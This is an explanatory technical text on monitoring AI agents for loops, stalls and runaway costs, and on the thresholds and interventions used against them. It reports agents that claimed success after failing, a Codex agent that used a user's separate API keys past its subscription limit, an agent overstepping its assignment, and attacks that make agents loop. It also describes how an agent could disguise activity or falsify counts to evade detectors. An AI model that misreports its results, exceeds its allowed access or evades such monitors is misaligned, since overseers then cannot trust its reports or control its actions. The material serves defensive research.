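Tests and file changes are good signals of progress in software work, but many tasks leave no such record. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) monitored single agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The agents solved 290 of 361 tasks. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with the agent claiming success and none with it admitting failure, so the agents' own reports were a poor guide to these failures. In one failed run, the agent wrote "Wait, I've been going in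 circles" and later reported that it was done.

CURA, the monitor, computes six signals at every step. Three measure how often the agent has recently used phrases such as "not working", how many tokens it produces, and how far the step's duration and other measurements depart from those in successful runs. The other three measure how much the screen differs from a prediction, how the agent's visits are spread over different screens, and whether the current screen is new. The monitor puts all six on a common scale and adds them into a score *S*, which is higher when the step looks more like trouble. New screens lower the score.

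A single high score means little, so CURA uses a cumulative sum, a method that E. S. Page published in 1954. The total *W* starts at zero, and after each step *t*

*W*_t = max(0, *W*_(t−1) + *S*_t − 0.5).

The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a threshold, for example 16.97. Suppose an agent has two ordinary difficulties and then gets stuck:

| Step | Score *S* | Calculation | Total *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
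| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 is below zero | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0 + 2.5 − 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.5 is below zero | 0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0 + 4.0 − 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 3.5 + 4.5 − 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 7.5 + 3.0 − 0.5 | 10.0 |
| 7 | 5.0 | 10.0 + 5.0 − 0.5 | 14.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 14.5 + 3.5 − 0.5 | 17.5 (alarm) |

The difficulty in step 2 disappears from the total once the agent recovers. Because *W* can't fall below zero, a long good start doesn't delay a later alarm. The method also catches mild trouble that persists. If every step scored 1, the total would rise by 0.5 each time and the alarm would sound at step 34.

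### Setting the threshold on successful runs

A lower threshold catches more failures but raises more false alarms. To limit false alarms, Kumar and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-then-Test, which needs only successful runs. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts the successful runs that would have set off the alarm and tests whether the underlying false-alarm rate could exceed the chosen limit. It stops at the first threshold where it can't rule this out and uses the previous one.

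With 290 successful runs and a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, a threshold passes if it flags at most 20 runs. If the true rate were above 10%, so few alarms would occur less than 5% of the time. The threshold of 16.97 passed, flagging 19 runs, or 6.6%. The procedure gives 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate on similar runs is at most 10%, but no guarantee about how many failures the alarm will catch.

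The guarantee holds only if the new runs are similar to the earlier ones. When the researchers gave the agent a stronger model for planning and kept the old threshold, the false-alarm rate tripled. Half of the successful runs took ten steps or fewer, so longer tasks would probably raise the rate too, as with the stock-market detectors. Gosmar and colleagues similarly recommend that their status server use a separate stall time for each agent and, where useful, each type of task, because generating an image can take much longer than writing text.

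*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also limits false alarms, but with rules that a person can read, such as "the tool call failed and the agent had already tried the same action". The evidence starts at 1, grows when a rule applies and shrinks when none does. If rules apply in 20% of the steps of a healthy run, the monitor could multiply the evidence by 2.5 when a rule applies and by 0.625 otherwise, which would keep it level on average in such a run (0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1). Three matches in a row would raise it from 1 to 15.6, above the alarm level of 10 for an error limit of 10%.

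### What the cumulative alarm caught

At the 10% limit, CURA's alarm caught 30 of the 71 failures (42.3%), a median of 31 steps before the end. When the researchers repeatedly set aside some successful runs to test the threshold, the alarm caught 41% of failures on average, with 5.6% false alarms.

Much simpler signals did almost as well as CURA. If we rank finished runs by total tokens, a random failed run comes above a random successful one 80% of the time. Combining eight signals raises this to 83%, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra signals helped somewhat more during a run. At the 10% limit, a cumulative alarm on tokens alone caught 34% of failures, as did an alarm that always sounded at step 40. CURA therefore caught about five more of the 71 failures than either alarm. At a stricter limit of 5%, it did about as well as the token alarm.

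CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications, but none of the five failures on tasks with documents or the media player, where the agents typically made a mistake quickly and reported success. An overseer looking only for loops can accept such misses. An agent trying to avoid the alarm could keep its runs short and leave out phrases such as "not working". Kumar and colleagues make no claim about such agents.

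### Loops without a repeated sequence

Six of the 71 failures reached the 100-step limit. The researchers reviewed them by hand and judged that four were loops. In three of these, the agent returned to the same spreadsheet dialog about every 15 steps while switching between menus, macros and scripts. In the fourth, it typed the same code five times. The other two agents were still making varied progress when the limit stopped them.

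Kumar and colleagues then tried to detect loops from the actions alone. Their rule flagged a loop when a sequence of three actions occurred at least three times over more than 40 steps and at most eight of the last 20 actions were new. It agreed with the manual review on 12 of 15 long runs. With so few runs, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

The rule wrongly flagged agents that were formatting table cells one at a time, which requires the same actions for every cell. It also missed agents that switched between different wrong approaches without repeating a sequence of actions. Changing the required number of repeats would reduce one error and increase the other. To tell these cases apart, a detector has to measure whether the table has more formatted cells than before. Kumar and colleagues likewise conclude that a practical detector needs a progress signal,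 such as a completed milestone or a changed file.

Software that can check the agents' work directly may not need a statistical threshold. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared a statistical monitor with a program that recalculated each run's stated total from the tool results. The program caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% with a false-alarm rate of 17%. However, somebody has to know what to recalculate before such a program can be written.

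### The same action in the same state

Repetition is stronger evidence of a loop if nothing has changed since the last attempt. *Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in LoopRoute, which supervises a model called Jev. Jev is fast and cheap, and chooses from a list of permitted actions without reasoning about them. LoopRoute counts how often Jev has taken each action in each observed state, and blocks an action if Jev proposes it for the third time in the same state. A stronger language model then takes two actions and returns control to Jev.

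The state includes facts such as the agent's location and what it is carrying. It leaves out the step number and the growing history, which change even in a loop. This merges similar states. The researchers had to choose suitable facts for each of three text-based test environments.

When Jev worked alone, some pairs of state and action occurred at least three times in these runs:

| Task | Failed runs with such repetition | Successful runs with such repetition |
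|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 30 of 30 | 14 of 104 |
| Finding the way on a map | 61 of 61 | 3 of 39 |
| Cooking | 44 of 46 | 7 of 54 |

Used as an alarm, this count would have caught 135 of 137 failures, with a false-alarm rate of 12%. It does so much better than CURA mainly because Jev nearly always fails by repeating itself, while the desktop agents often stopped early and reported success.

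Blocking repeated actions raised the success rate less than bringing in a stronger model did. On the map task, Jev alone succeeded in 39% of runs. A version that blocked repeats without calling another model cut excess repetitions from 5,462 to 42 and succeeded in 62% of runs. LoopRoute, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the stronger model, left 282 excess repetitions but succeeded in 97%. A detector that counted only repetitions would therefore have rated the blocking version above LoopRoute.

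The timing of the help also seems to matter. Yu and colleagues separately tested letting another language model, GLM-5.3, take about the same number of actions at random moments. This random version succeeded in 74% of map tasks, compared with 99% for LoopRoute. But it returned control after one action instead of two, which may explain part of the gap.

An alarm that waits for repetition comes too late if a single action can ruin the task. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking games when it made every decision. When it only helped Jev through LoopRoute, the pair solved 83, and all 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev.

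### Asking a model to confirm the loop

CANDID (Lee and Choi, 2026), built for small models that operate a desktop, adds a second check to rule-based loop detection. A rule first flags a proposed action if, for instance, it would be the third click near the same place in a short period or would complete a repeating cycle of two to four actions. The model operating the desktop then receives the task, the current screen and the recent actions, and judges whether the agent is stuck. CANDID withholds the rule's evidence so that it doesn't influence the answer. If the model answers yes, it proposes four alternative actions, and CANDID removes any that would continue the loop.

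The confirmation lets the rule be sensitive without every suspicion causing an interruption, but it doesn't eliminate false alarms. On one model, loop recovery raised the success rate from 32.8% to 34.8%. The rate fell to 33.0% when the rule was triggered by two similar actions instead of three, and Lee and Choi suggest that CANDID was then interrupting useful repetition. The rise and the fall are each nearly twice the standard deviation between trials, about one percentage point, but each rate is an average of only three to five trials.

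Lee and Choi could not measure how often the confirmation was correct, because the benchmark scores whole tasks, not individual steps. A model that fails to detect that it is stuck may also fail to confirm it. Using a different model for the confirmation would make the check more independent but cost more. CANDID also checks for fairly local patterns, so it could miss an agent that returns to the same dialog every 15 steps.

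### One alarm per agent or one for the team

With a false-alarm rate of 6.6%, an overseer watching 1,000 healthy runs would get about 66 alarms. Most alarms will be false if real failures are rare, as with the stock-market assistant.

The false-alarm rate rises further when agents work in teams. If ten agents each have such an alarm and the errors are independent, at least one alarm will sound in about half of all healthy teams. To bring the team's rate back to 6.6%, each agent's rate could be no higher than about 0.7%. Establishing that limit with 95% confidence would take about 440 successful runs with no false alarms. Raising the alarm threshold to reach that rate would also miss more failures.

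The opposite error is harder to fix by adjusting thresholds, because two agents can each appear to work normally while their exchange makes no progress. The writer receives a new objection every time, and the reviewer receives a new draft. Neither repeats an action in the same state, so LoopRoute's count would stay low. Judging progress by content can even make the problem harder to detect. In the livelock that Lyu and colleagues describe, each of two agents keeps changing values the other relies on, and each responds reasonably to the other's latest change. Both find new content whenever they reread the file, so a breaker that treats changed content as progress would never trip.

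The overseer therefore needs a progress signal for the joint result, such as the number of objections still open. A monitor can count the rounds since that number last reached a new low and stop the exchange when the count reaches a limit. A pair that starts with five objections can reach a new low at most five times, so the exchange must eventually end. If the monitor instead restarted its count after every improvement, a pair that kept going from five objections to three and back could continue forever. The drawback of counting only new lows is that a reviewer who discovers a serious new problem may seem to have set the work back.

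An alarm for the whole team doesn't show which agent to interrupt. On the platform that Shaikh and colleagues studied, the orchestrator once reopened five components because of a fault in two. Agents working on the other three then damaged correct code.

### What a false alarm costs

Whether an alarm helps depends as much on the response as on the detector. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a simple formula. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail without intervention, *r* the share of those that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. The success rate then changes by

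*pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*,

which is positive only if *p* > *d* / (*r* + *d*).

An accurate detector can still do harm if agents react badly to interruption. Vasudev and colleagues trained a model to predict failures, and it ranked a failing case above a successful one 94% of the time. But on a set of research questions, its interventions reduced one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, whether the system undid the agent's last action or only added a warning. Another agent lost at most four percentage points on the same questions.

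The next table applies five possible responses to the 66 false alarms from 1,000 healthy runs. The times are illustrative.

| Response | Cost of 66 false alarms | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | 66 short messages | The hint distracts an agent that was on course |
| Pause | 66 hours of delay, at one hour each | Other agents wait for the paused one |
| Stronger model | At least 66 extra model calls | The stronger model undoes good work |
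| Person | 11 hours of attention, at ten minutes each | The person starts to ignore alarms |
| Stop | Up to 66 successful results | Completed work is lost |

A hint is the easiest response, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. In a test by Lee and Choi, a small model that received a hint to change its approach repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. Hints still raised its overall success rate from 35.3% to 37.0%. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) combined hints for stalled coding agents with a method that shortened old tool results. The combination raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169 when the model had little room for text, but the experiment doesn't show how much the hints contributed.

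A pause preserves the work and gives the overseer time to investigate, but none of these studies tested pausing on its own. In a team of agents, a pause also adds a wait that a deadlock detector has to recognise as deliberate.

Handing over to a stronger model has better support. Kumar and colleagues reran tasks with a stronger model that stepped in when the alarm sounded, using a looser limit of 20% on false alarms. The stronger model rescued 23 of 70 failures. The alarm had also flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs, and eight of those failed when rerun, so the number of solved tasks rose from 290 to 305. By the formula, this response helps if more than about 8% of runs would otherwise fail, and here about 20% did. Some of the rescues may have been luck, since an agent can succeed on a second attempt without help. Dubey tested for this with a control that only resampled, which recovered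 16% of failures. Returning flagged runs to an earlier step and trying again from there recovered 45%.

A short handover can also be inexpensive. On the household tasks, Jev alone cost 0.7 cents per task and GPT-6 Astra alone cost 46 cents. Combining them with LoopRoute cost 5.3 cents per task and solved every task, as GPT-6 Astra did alone.

Stopping a run can't make it succeed, so it can only lower the share of tasks solved. In the CURA experiment, stopping at the alarm would have saved 28% of output tokens but reduced the share of solved tasks from 80% to 72%. Stopping makes more sense when most runs fail anyway. Chen and colleagues tested their alarm on a small coding model whose output was correct only 18% of the time. Stopping saved 34% of the tokens, with a false-alarm rate of 13.6%. Of the remaining output, 22% was correct.

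If the overseer can restart the task, stopping it may cost less than asking a person. A solved desktop task cost 8.5 cents on average, so repeating 66 of them would cost about $5.60, compared with 11 hours of somebody's time. Restarting is harder to justify for a five-hour software project, or for an agent that has already sent half of a batch of e-mails.

Overseers can also combine responses, starting with a mild one. The platform in *Agent Mesh* gives some stalled repairs one more round with a stronger model before it stops them. A fixed order is useful because an alarm rarely reveals the cause. Kumar and colleagues tried to predict from their signals which failures a better plan would fix, but their predictions were close to chance.

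## Loops that grow: two pricing programs and a coding agent that multiplied

When a run is stuck in a steady loop, an alarm that sounds ten rounds late wastes ten rounds of work. In an escalating loop, each round is bigger than the last, so the same delay can waste more work than the run had done before the delay began. The best-documented example of an escalating loop involves two simple pricing programs and no language model.

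In spring 2011, a member of the biologist Michael Eisen's lab wanted to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Eisen (2011) recounts in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. The next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million, according to Eisen's account as quoted in Techdirt's *The Infinite Loop Of Algorithmic Pricing On Amazon*.

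The two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each used a program that set its price from the other's. Eisen worked out both rules, which Braverman (2011), in *Amazon's $24m book*, quotes:

1. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's.
2. Several hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

According to Eisen, as summarised in Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. The other seller, bordeebook, probably had no copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere, so it added a margin. Either rule is harmless if the other seller keeps its price fixed. If bordeebook had always charged $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 and stayed there.

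Together, the two rules multiply the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, in every round. The number of rounds needed to get from $100 to $1 million is therefore

ln(1,000,000 / 100) / ln(1.268) ≈ 38.7.

At one round a day, the price passes a million dollars on the 39th day. The same two multipliers also explain the rest of the increase. Starting from $1,730,045.91, ten rounds followed by bordeebook's usual markup give a price within $100 of the book's peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

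Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports that someone at profnath then noticed and cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program automatically followed with $134.97. The cut left the pricing rules unchanged, so if profnath had switched its old program back on, the book would have passed a million dollars again within 39 days.

### Loop gain

The factor of 1.268 is the loop gain, the size of a change after one trip around the loop divided by its size before. If profnath raises its price by $1, bordeebook raises its own by about $1.27, and profnath's next price is then about $1.27 higher. After *n* rounds, a change of size *x* becomes *x* times the gain to the power *n*.

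A disturbance dies out when the gain is below 1. Suppose bordeebook had charged $60 plus 40% of profnath's price. The gain would be 0.4 × 0.9983, or about 0.4, and both prices would settle just below $100. If somebody at profnath typed a price $900 too high, the error would shrink to $359 after one round and to about nine cents after ten.

With a gain of exactly 1, a disturbance persists. If each seller copied the other's price, the typing error would remain until someone corrected it. With a gain above 1, even a tiny disturbance grows.

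A maximum price breaks the loop. Once the price reaches that limit, further increases by one seller no longer affect the other, so the gain falls to zero. Eisen noted that neither program had such a check.

Gain measures growth per round, so the danger also depends on how long a round takes. The booksellers' programs took a day per round. Two programs that applied the same rules once a second would raise a price from $100 to $1 million in 39 seconds, before anyone could read an alert.

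### Tasks that create tasks

For agents that start other agents, the matching measure is *m*, the average number of new tasks each task creates. If a job starts with 100 tasks, the next generation has on average 100*m*, the one after it 100*m*², and so on.

| Generation | *m* = 0.8 | *m* = 1.0 | *m* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 64 | 100 | 225 |
| 4 | 41 | 100 | 506 |
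| 6 | 26 | 100 | 1,139 |
| 8 | 17 | 100 | 2,563 |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 5,767 |
| Total, generations 0 to 10 | 457 | 1,100 | 17,100 |

If each task creates fewer than one new task on average (*m* < 1), the total number of tasks stays finite, so a team can delegate heavily and still finish. Each starting task leads on average to 1 / (1 − *m*) tasks, counting itself, which is five for *m* = 0.8 and twenty for *m* = 0.95.

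These are averages, and a single run can differ from them. Suppose each task has a 75% chance of creating two new tasks and otherwise creates none, so that *m* is 1.5. The probability *q* that a job starting from one task eventually dies out satisfies *q* = 0.25 + 0.75*q*², because the job ends if the first task creates nothing or if the chains of tasks started by both new tasks end. The solution below 1 is *q* = 1/3. A third of such jobs stop by themselves, so a developer who sees the system finish in two trials has learned little about whether it is safe.

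A runtime that records which task created which can estimate *m* directly, but it has to average over finished tasks only. Suppose 100 finished tasks have created 150 others, which have only just begun. Dividing 150 by all 250 tasks gives 0.6, which looks safe, but dividing by the 100 finished tasks gives 1.5. The error is largest when a loop is growing quickly, because most of its tasks have only just begun.

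### Fifteen thousand calls in an hour

A large bill doesn't by itself show that a loop grew. In September 2026, Google's security firm Mandiant published *AI risk and resilience*, a report on risks from AI in companies. Pogorelec (2026) based the headline *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* on one of its cases, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells that case in more detail.

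A financial-services company had an agent that investigated anomalies in its accounts and could both read and change its billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and when the tool that should have formatted the record failed, the agent kept trying to force a correction. In under an hour, with no attacker involved, it made more than 15,000 expensive calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

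That is over 250 calls a minute, at roughly $3.30 a call. An agent that waited for each reply before making the next call could hardly reach four calls a second, so this one probably made many at once. Churchill also describes each attempt as a burst of calls.

Churchill calls this a recursive loop, but a recursive loop doesn't have to grow. The account describes one agent repeating its attempts and mentions no helpers or growing batches, so the loop was probably fast but steady. The hourly total doesn't show whether the loop grew, because a loop that made four calls in the first five minutes and doubled its rate every five minutes would also have reached 15,000 calls within an hour.

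### A coding agent that started its own programs

In a case from July 2026, a coding agent multiplied the number of programs at work. The user describes it in a post on OpenAI's forum, *My codex session hit its subscription limit*. The user had told Codex to continue until the work was done. When the session reached its subscription limit, the agent wrote a program that called models through a separate account, where OpenAI charges for every request. It could do this because the access keys were in a project file. The program could also switch to Google's Gemini, and both companies charged the user.

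On 19 July, child processes started by the agent made 1,917 requests and used 62.2 million tokens, which cost about $453. The user had set a spending limit of $600, but the bill for the month reached $812.47. The request log in Codex showed none of this traffic because the child processes, not Codex itself, made the calls. An alarm that relied on this log would have recorded a drop in activity just as the expensive requests began. The user found the requests on the billing page.

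The requests came at an average of 80 an hour, less than a hundredth of the accounting agent's rate. The post gives only a total for the day, which doesn't show whether the rate was rising. It also doesn't describe any child processes writing further programs of their own, so by the measure above there is evidence that the agent created only one generation of helpers. Of these three cases, only the book price has a record showing growth from one round to the next.

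### Measuring growth while it happens

A runtime can detect growth by counting an activity, such as new tasks or model calls, in successive time windows of equal length. The simplest measure is the ratio of each window's count to the previous one's. A ratio that stays near 1 means the activity is steady, and one that stays well above 1 means it is growing.

The other common measure uses logarithms. If activity multiplies by *g* in every window, the count in window *t* is *A*_t = *A*_0 × *g*^*t*, and so

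ln *A*_t = ln *A*_0 + *t* × ln *g*.

On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line with a slope of ln *g*. The runtime can fit a line to the last few windows and calculate *g* from its slope. For five windows, the slope of the best-fitting line is

(−2 ln *A*_1 − ln *A*_2 + ln *A*_4 + 2 ln *A*_5) / 10.

Suppose the counts are 4, 7, 15, 14 and 59. An alarm that requires four rises in a row would not sound, because the count fell from 15 to 14. A line fitted to the natural logarithms of the counts still shows the trend. Its slope is 0.61, which means the count grows by a factor of about 1.84 per window.

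Small counts need caution because chance alone can change them by a large percentage. If calls occur independently at a steady average of 20 per window, a window will exceed the previous one by 37% or more about one time in six. At an average of 200, this happens less than once in a thousand windows. Agents' calls tend to come in bursts, so real counts vary more than this. Requiring several rises in a row helps, since four rises of at least 30% mean that activity has nearly tripled.

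The table uses the accounting case to compare a growth alarm with a fixed ceiling. It shows two ways that 15,000 calls could accumulate in an hour, at the same price per call. The ceiling is 1,000 calls in total, and the growth alarm sounds when the number of calls rises by at least 30% from one five-minute window to the next, four times in a row.

| | Steady | Doubling every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
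| Calls in the first five minutes | 1,250 | 4 |
| Calls in the last five minutes | 1,250 | about 7,500 |
| Ceiling reached | After 4 minutes | After about 40 minutes |
| Cost at the ceiling | About $3,300 | About $3,300 |
| Growth alarm | Never | After 25 minutes |
| Cost at the growth alarm | – | About $380 |

The growth alarm is faster only if the loop is growing, and even then a ceiling of 100 calls would have sounded just as early. The growth alarm's main advantage is that the overseer doesn't have to know how large a healthy run may get. If a team sometimes needs 10,000 calls, its ceiling has to be above 10,000. The doubling loop would reach that number after about 57 minutes and cost about $33,000, whereas the growth alarm would still sound at $380.

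When a loop doubles every five minutes, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the alarm by only about 17 minutes and allows ten times the cost.

The threshold and window length have to fit the loop. The book's price rose by 27% a day, so an alarm that required daily rises of 30% would not have gone off even when the price reached $23 million. With a 20% threshold, four daily rises from $100 would have triggered the alarm at $259. Hour-long windows would not have worked, because nearly all of them would have shown no change. A loop that doubles every five minutes grows by only 15% a minute, so an overseer who shortens the windows must also lower the threshold.

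The data must also arrive quickly. According to InfoQ (2026), Amazon's cloud logs record a call to a model within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. A cost alarm would have sounded long after the accounting agent's hour was over, so an alarm based on the number of calls is safer. Even a ten-minute delay matters in a loop that doubles every five minutes, because activity quadruples before the alarm sounds.

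### Healthy growth

Every large job grows at the start. An orchestrator might start three agents, which each start three more, which each do the same. The runtime counts 1, 3, 9 and 27 new tasks in successive minutes, and so far the job looks just like a runaway loop. The difference appears only when the 27 agents begin to work without starting any more. An overseer can wait another minute or two to see whether this happens, but a runaway loop would add 243 new tasks in the second of those minutes.

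A planned fan-out, in which an orchestrator hands out many tasks, is easier to recognise if it happens in one step. The number of tasks might jump from one to a hundred and then stop growing, so a rule that requires four rises ignores it. If the orchestrator hands out the work in stages, the runtime could compare the number of tasks started with the number planned. An orchestrator that announced 400 file checks but has started 900 needs attention.

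Activity can also grow because people use the agents more. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about once a month. At that rate, daily counts would rise by only 2.3% a day, which most alarms would ignore, but an alarm that compared whole months would sound every time. Dividing activity by the number of requests from people removes some of this effect, because calls per request stay the same if twice as many people use the agents but rise in an escalating loop.

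Steady heavy use can cause false alarms from a usage ceiling, but not from an alarm that tracks growth. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, posted a bill of $1,305,088.81 for 7.6 million requests in 30 days. Tom's Hardware reports that a team of three generated them with about 100 instances of Codex, which review code and write fixes. They averaged more than 10,000 requests an hour, about 70% of the accounting agent's rate. A growth alarm would not have gone off once all the instances were running.

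### Loops that do not grow

The growth alarm would be just as silent during a steady loop. It would miss the relay between Ash and Flux, whether it lasted an hour or nine days, because each message led to only one reply. It would also miss the most likely version of the accounting incident, except for one jump when the loop began.

A user's report on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.6*, describes another probable case. On 29 July 2026, a Codex session made 25,000 calls, restarted 76 times and produced no results. The user suspected that the program was caught in a cycle of restarting and shortening its conversation to make room. Earlier that month, the same user's much bigger jobs had made more calls and finished normally. The number of restarts without a result might have distinguished the failed session from these jobs, but the number of calls and their growth would not have.

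Some costs rise too steadily to trigger a growth alarm. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by rulestack, describes a single prompt that kept a coding agent busy for 23 hours. Of the 3.57 billion tokens, 22 long-lived helper agents used 2.34 billion. If every turn lengthens an agent's conversation by the same amount, as in Bisheng's loop, the cost per call doubles between turns 10 and 20, but the next doublings take 20 turns and then 40. The ratio of each window's cost to the previous window's therefore falls towards 1, although the bill keeps rising.

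A limit on simultaneous agents can also hide an escalating loop. Suppose the runtime allows at most 50 agents to run at once, and each agent creates two new tasks when it finishes, so the number of tasks doubles each round. After six rounds all 50 places are full, and the number of running agents stays constant while the queue of waiting tasks keeps growing. To detect this, the runtime has to count the tasks that agents create as well as those it has started.

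## When a participant is hostile: which signals can still be trusted

A growth alarm is useful only if nobody tampers with its counts, and most other detectors also assume that agents and tools are honest or at worst mistaken. Experiments have shown that an outsider can make honest agents loop and that one affected agent can pass a loop on to others. An agent might also deliberately disguise its own unproductive activity, but so far this claim rests mainly on argument, with indirect evidence.

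### Outsiders who make honest agents loop

The non-owner who started the relay between Ash and Flux could write to both assistants. Other outsiders need less access, because agents read web pages, documents and tool output. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such content can corrupt an agent's judgement of whether it has finished. Across eight models, the attacks made agents take 3.57 times as many steps on average, and 25 times as many in the worst case. The attacks were less effective on tasks with a checkable answer, such as mathematical problems, than on open-ended ones.

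An outsider can also exploit a team's structure to cause a loop. In *From Monoliths to Swarms*, Malla and Siby (2026) used the CrewAI framework to build a team of seven honest agents that browsed a simulated web. The attacker controlled only some of the pages, but these led one agent to delegate to a second, which delegated back to the first. A single agent doing the same job was immune because it had nobody to delegate to. The table shows how many of twelve runs failed this way for each model.

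| Model | Ordinary instructions | With added security instructions | With a planning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With ordinary instructions, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs on the three vulnerable models. GPT-5.4 had only twelve runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 81%. The circular delegation left a tool call unanswered, so the run crashed instead of continuing forever. An operator would have found an obscure technical error in the log but no sign of an attack.

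Other attacks let the task succeed and only raise its cost. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave six models access to malicious tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. In the most extreme case, output rose from 87 tokens per request to 57,255, a factor of 658. The factor is large partly because output was so short without the attack. Another model produced 90,298 tokens under attack, but this was only 95 times its normal output. Agents still solved most tasks, and monitors that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The experiments ran in a controlled emulator, so costs in a live system may differ.

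A tool can keep an agent busy even when its reports are accurate. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) examines a hostile customer of a company that pays for its agents' model calls. The customer supplies a tool that correctly reports whether some background work has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that it has. If new updates keep arriving, the agent may go on checking long after it has completed the actual task. In one comparison, the agent made five calls when there were no updates and 40, its limit, when they kept coming. On another benchmark, requests rose by a factor of 94. When the tool checked only a fixed set of updates, those that existed at the first query, the agent stopped after 22 calls.

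### Loops that spread and loops that hide

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, February 2025) showed that a single malicious message could block one agent and then spread to every agent it could reach. A blocked agent kept producing the same useless response. In groups of ten, the attack blocked 30% to 92% of the agents, depending on the model and the framework. In star-shaped networks, where one agent connects to all the others (as an orchestrator connects to its sub-agents), it blocked 92% to 98%.

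The models in that study, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are long out of date, so its percentages don't describe current agents. The agents had also been attacked themselves and were passing on what they had received, and none of them was trying to harm the team.

The nearest evidence on disguised activity concerns an agent that misjudged its own work. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent make repeated changes and measured their effect with simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought none or made things worse. A second model reviewed the full text and every change, but 44% of the rounds it accepted had made the result worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

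This was a small pilot, and nothing suggests that the agent meant to deceive. But if an honest agent's reports can be this inaccurate, an overseer who relies on reports has little protection against a dishonest agent.

### False waits and false acknowledgements

A wait-for graph built from agents' own declarations can miss a real deadlock or show a false one. Suppose a writer and a reviewer are waiting for each other, but the reviewer doesn't declare its wait. The graph has one arrow and no cycle, so the detector misses the deadlock. If the writer is waiting for the reviewer, and the reviewer is free to work but declares that it is waiting for the writer, the graph shows a cycle even though there is no deadlock. A runtime that resolves deadlocks by aborting an agent may then abort the healthy writer.

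A detector that relies on the runtime's own records will not count waits that an agent invents. In the crew that Malla and Siby tested, every delegation was a tool call, so a runtime that checked for cycles could have refused the second delegation without asking either agent. These records cannot stop an agent from taking a lock and keeping it, so locks also need a time limit.

If several companies run the agents, a runtime may be dishonest. It can hide a real cycle by discarding a probe, or cause a false alarm by returning a probe that never went round the ring. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) points out that the established theory of cause and effect between messages relies heavily on participants being correct. *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) cites the stronger result that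 no method based on the classical communication primitives can reliably detect which events influenced which if some participants can deviate arbitrarily and message delays have no upper limit.

This is a concern for consistent snapshots, which depend on the same order of events. It matters less when all of a team's messages pass through one trusted runtime, because that runtime can record the order itself.

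False acknowledgements can hide unfinished work. In Huang's method, one agent can hide another's work by returning more weight than it holds. Suppose the orchestrator holds a weight of 30/32, and A and E hold 1/32 each. If E returns 2/32, the orchestrator's total reaches 1 and it announces that all work has finished while A is still working.

The runtime can keep the weights itself, or senders can sign the amounts they hand over. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check, so E could not return more than it had received. E could still return the correct amount and keep working. To limit the damage, the runtime can withdraw E's access to files and services when E reports that it has finished, and restore that access when new work arrives.

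*Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) tests a similar control, a monitor that blocks any action on a resource outside the agent's assignment, without relying on what the agent says about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 overstepped its assignment in 27 of 40 runs without the monitor and in none with it. The design guarantees the zero, because the monitor blocks exactly the actions that the test counts as violations.

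### Altered counts and varied text

An agent that resets a hop count to zero can hide a loop, and one that raises it to the limit can cause a healthy task to be refused. Under a rule like Lambda's, which applies the highest count in a batch to the whole batch, one falsely high count could block every message in it.

Signing prevents an agent from changing the count if the runtime signs the number together with the identity of the task and the message. Otherwise, an agent could attach an old, low count to a new message. An agent can still leave out the count and present old work as a new request. The recipient can refuse unsigned messages from other agents, or accept only a small number from each sender.

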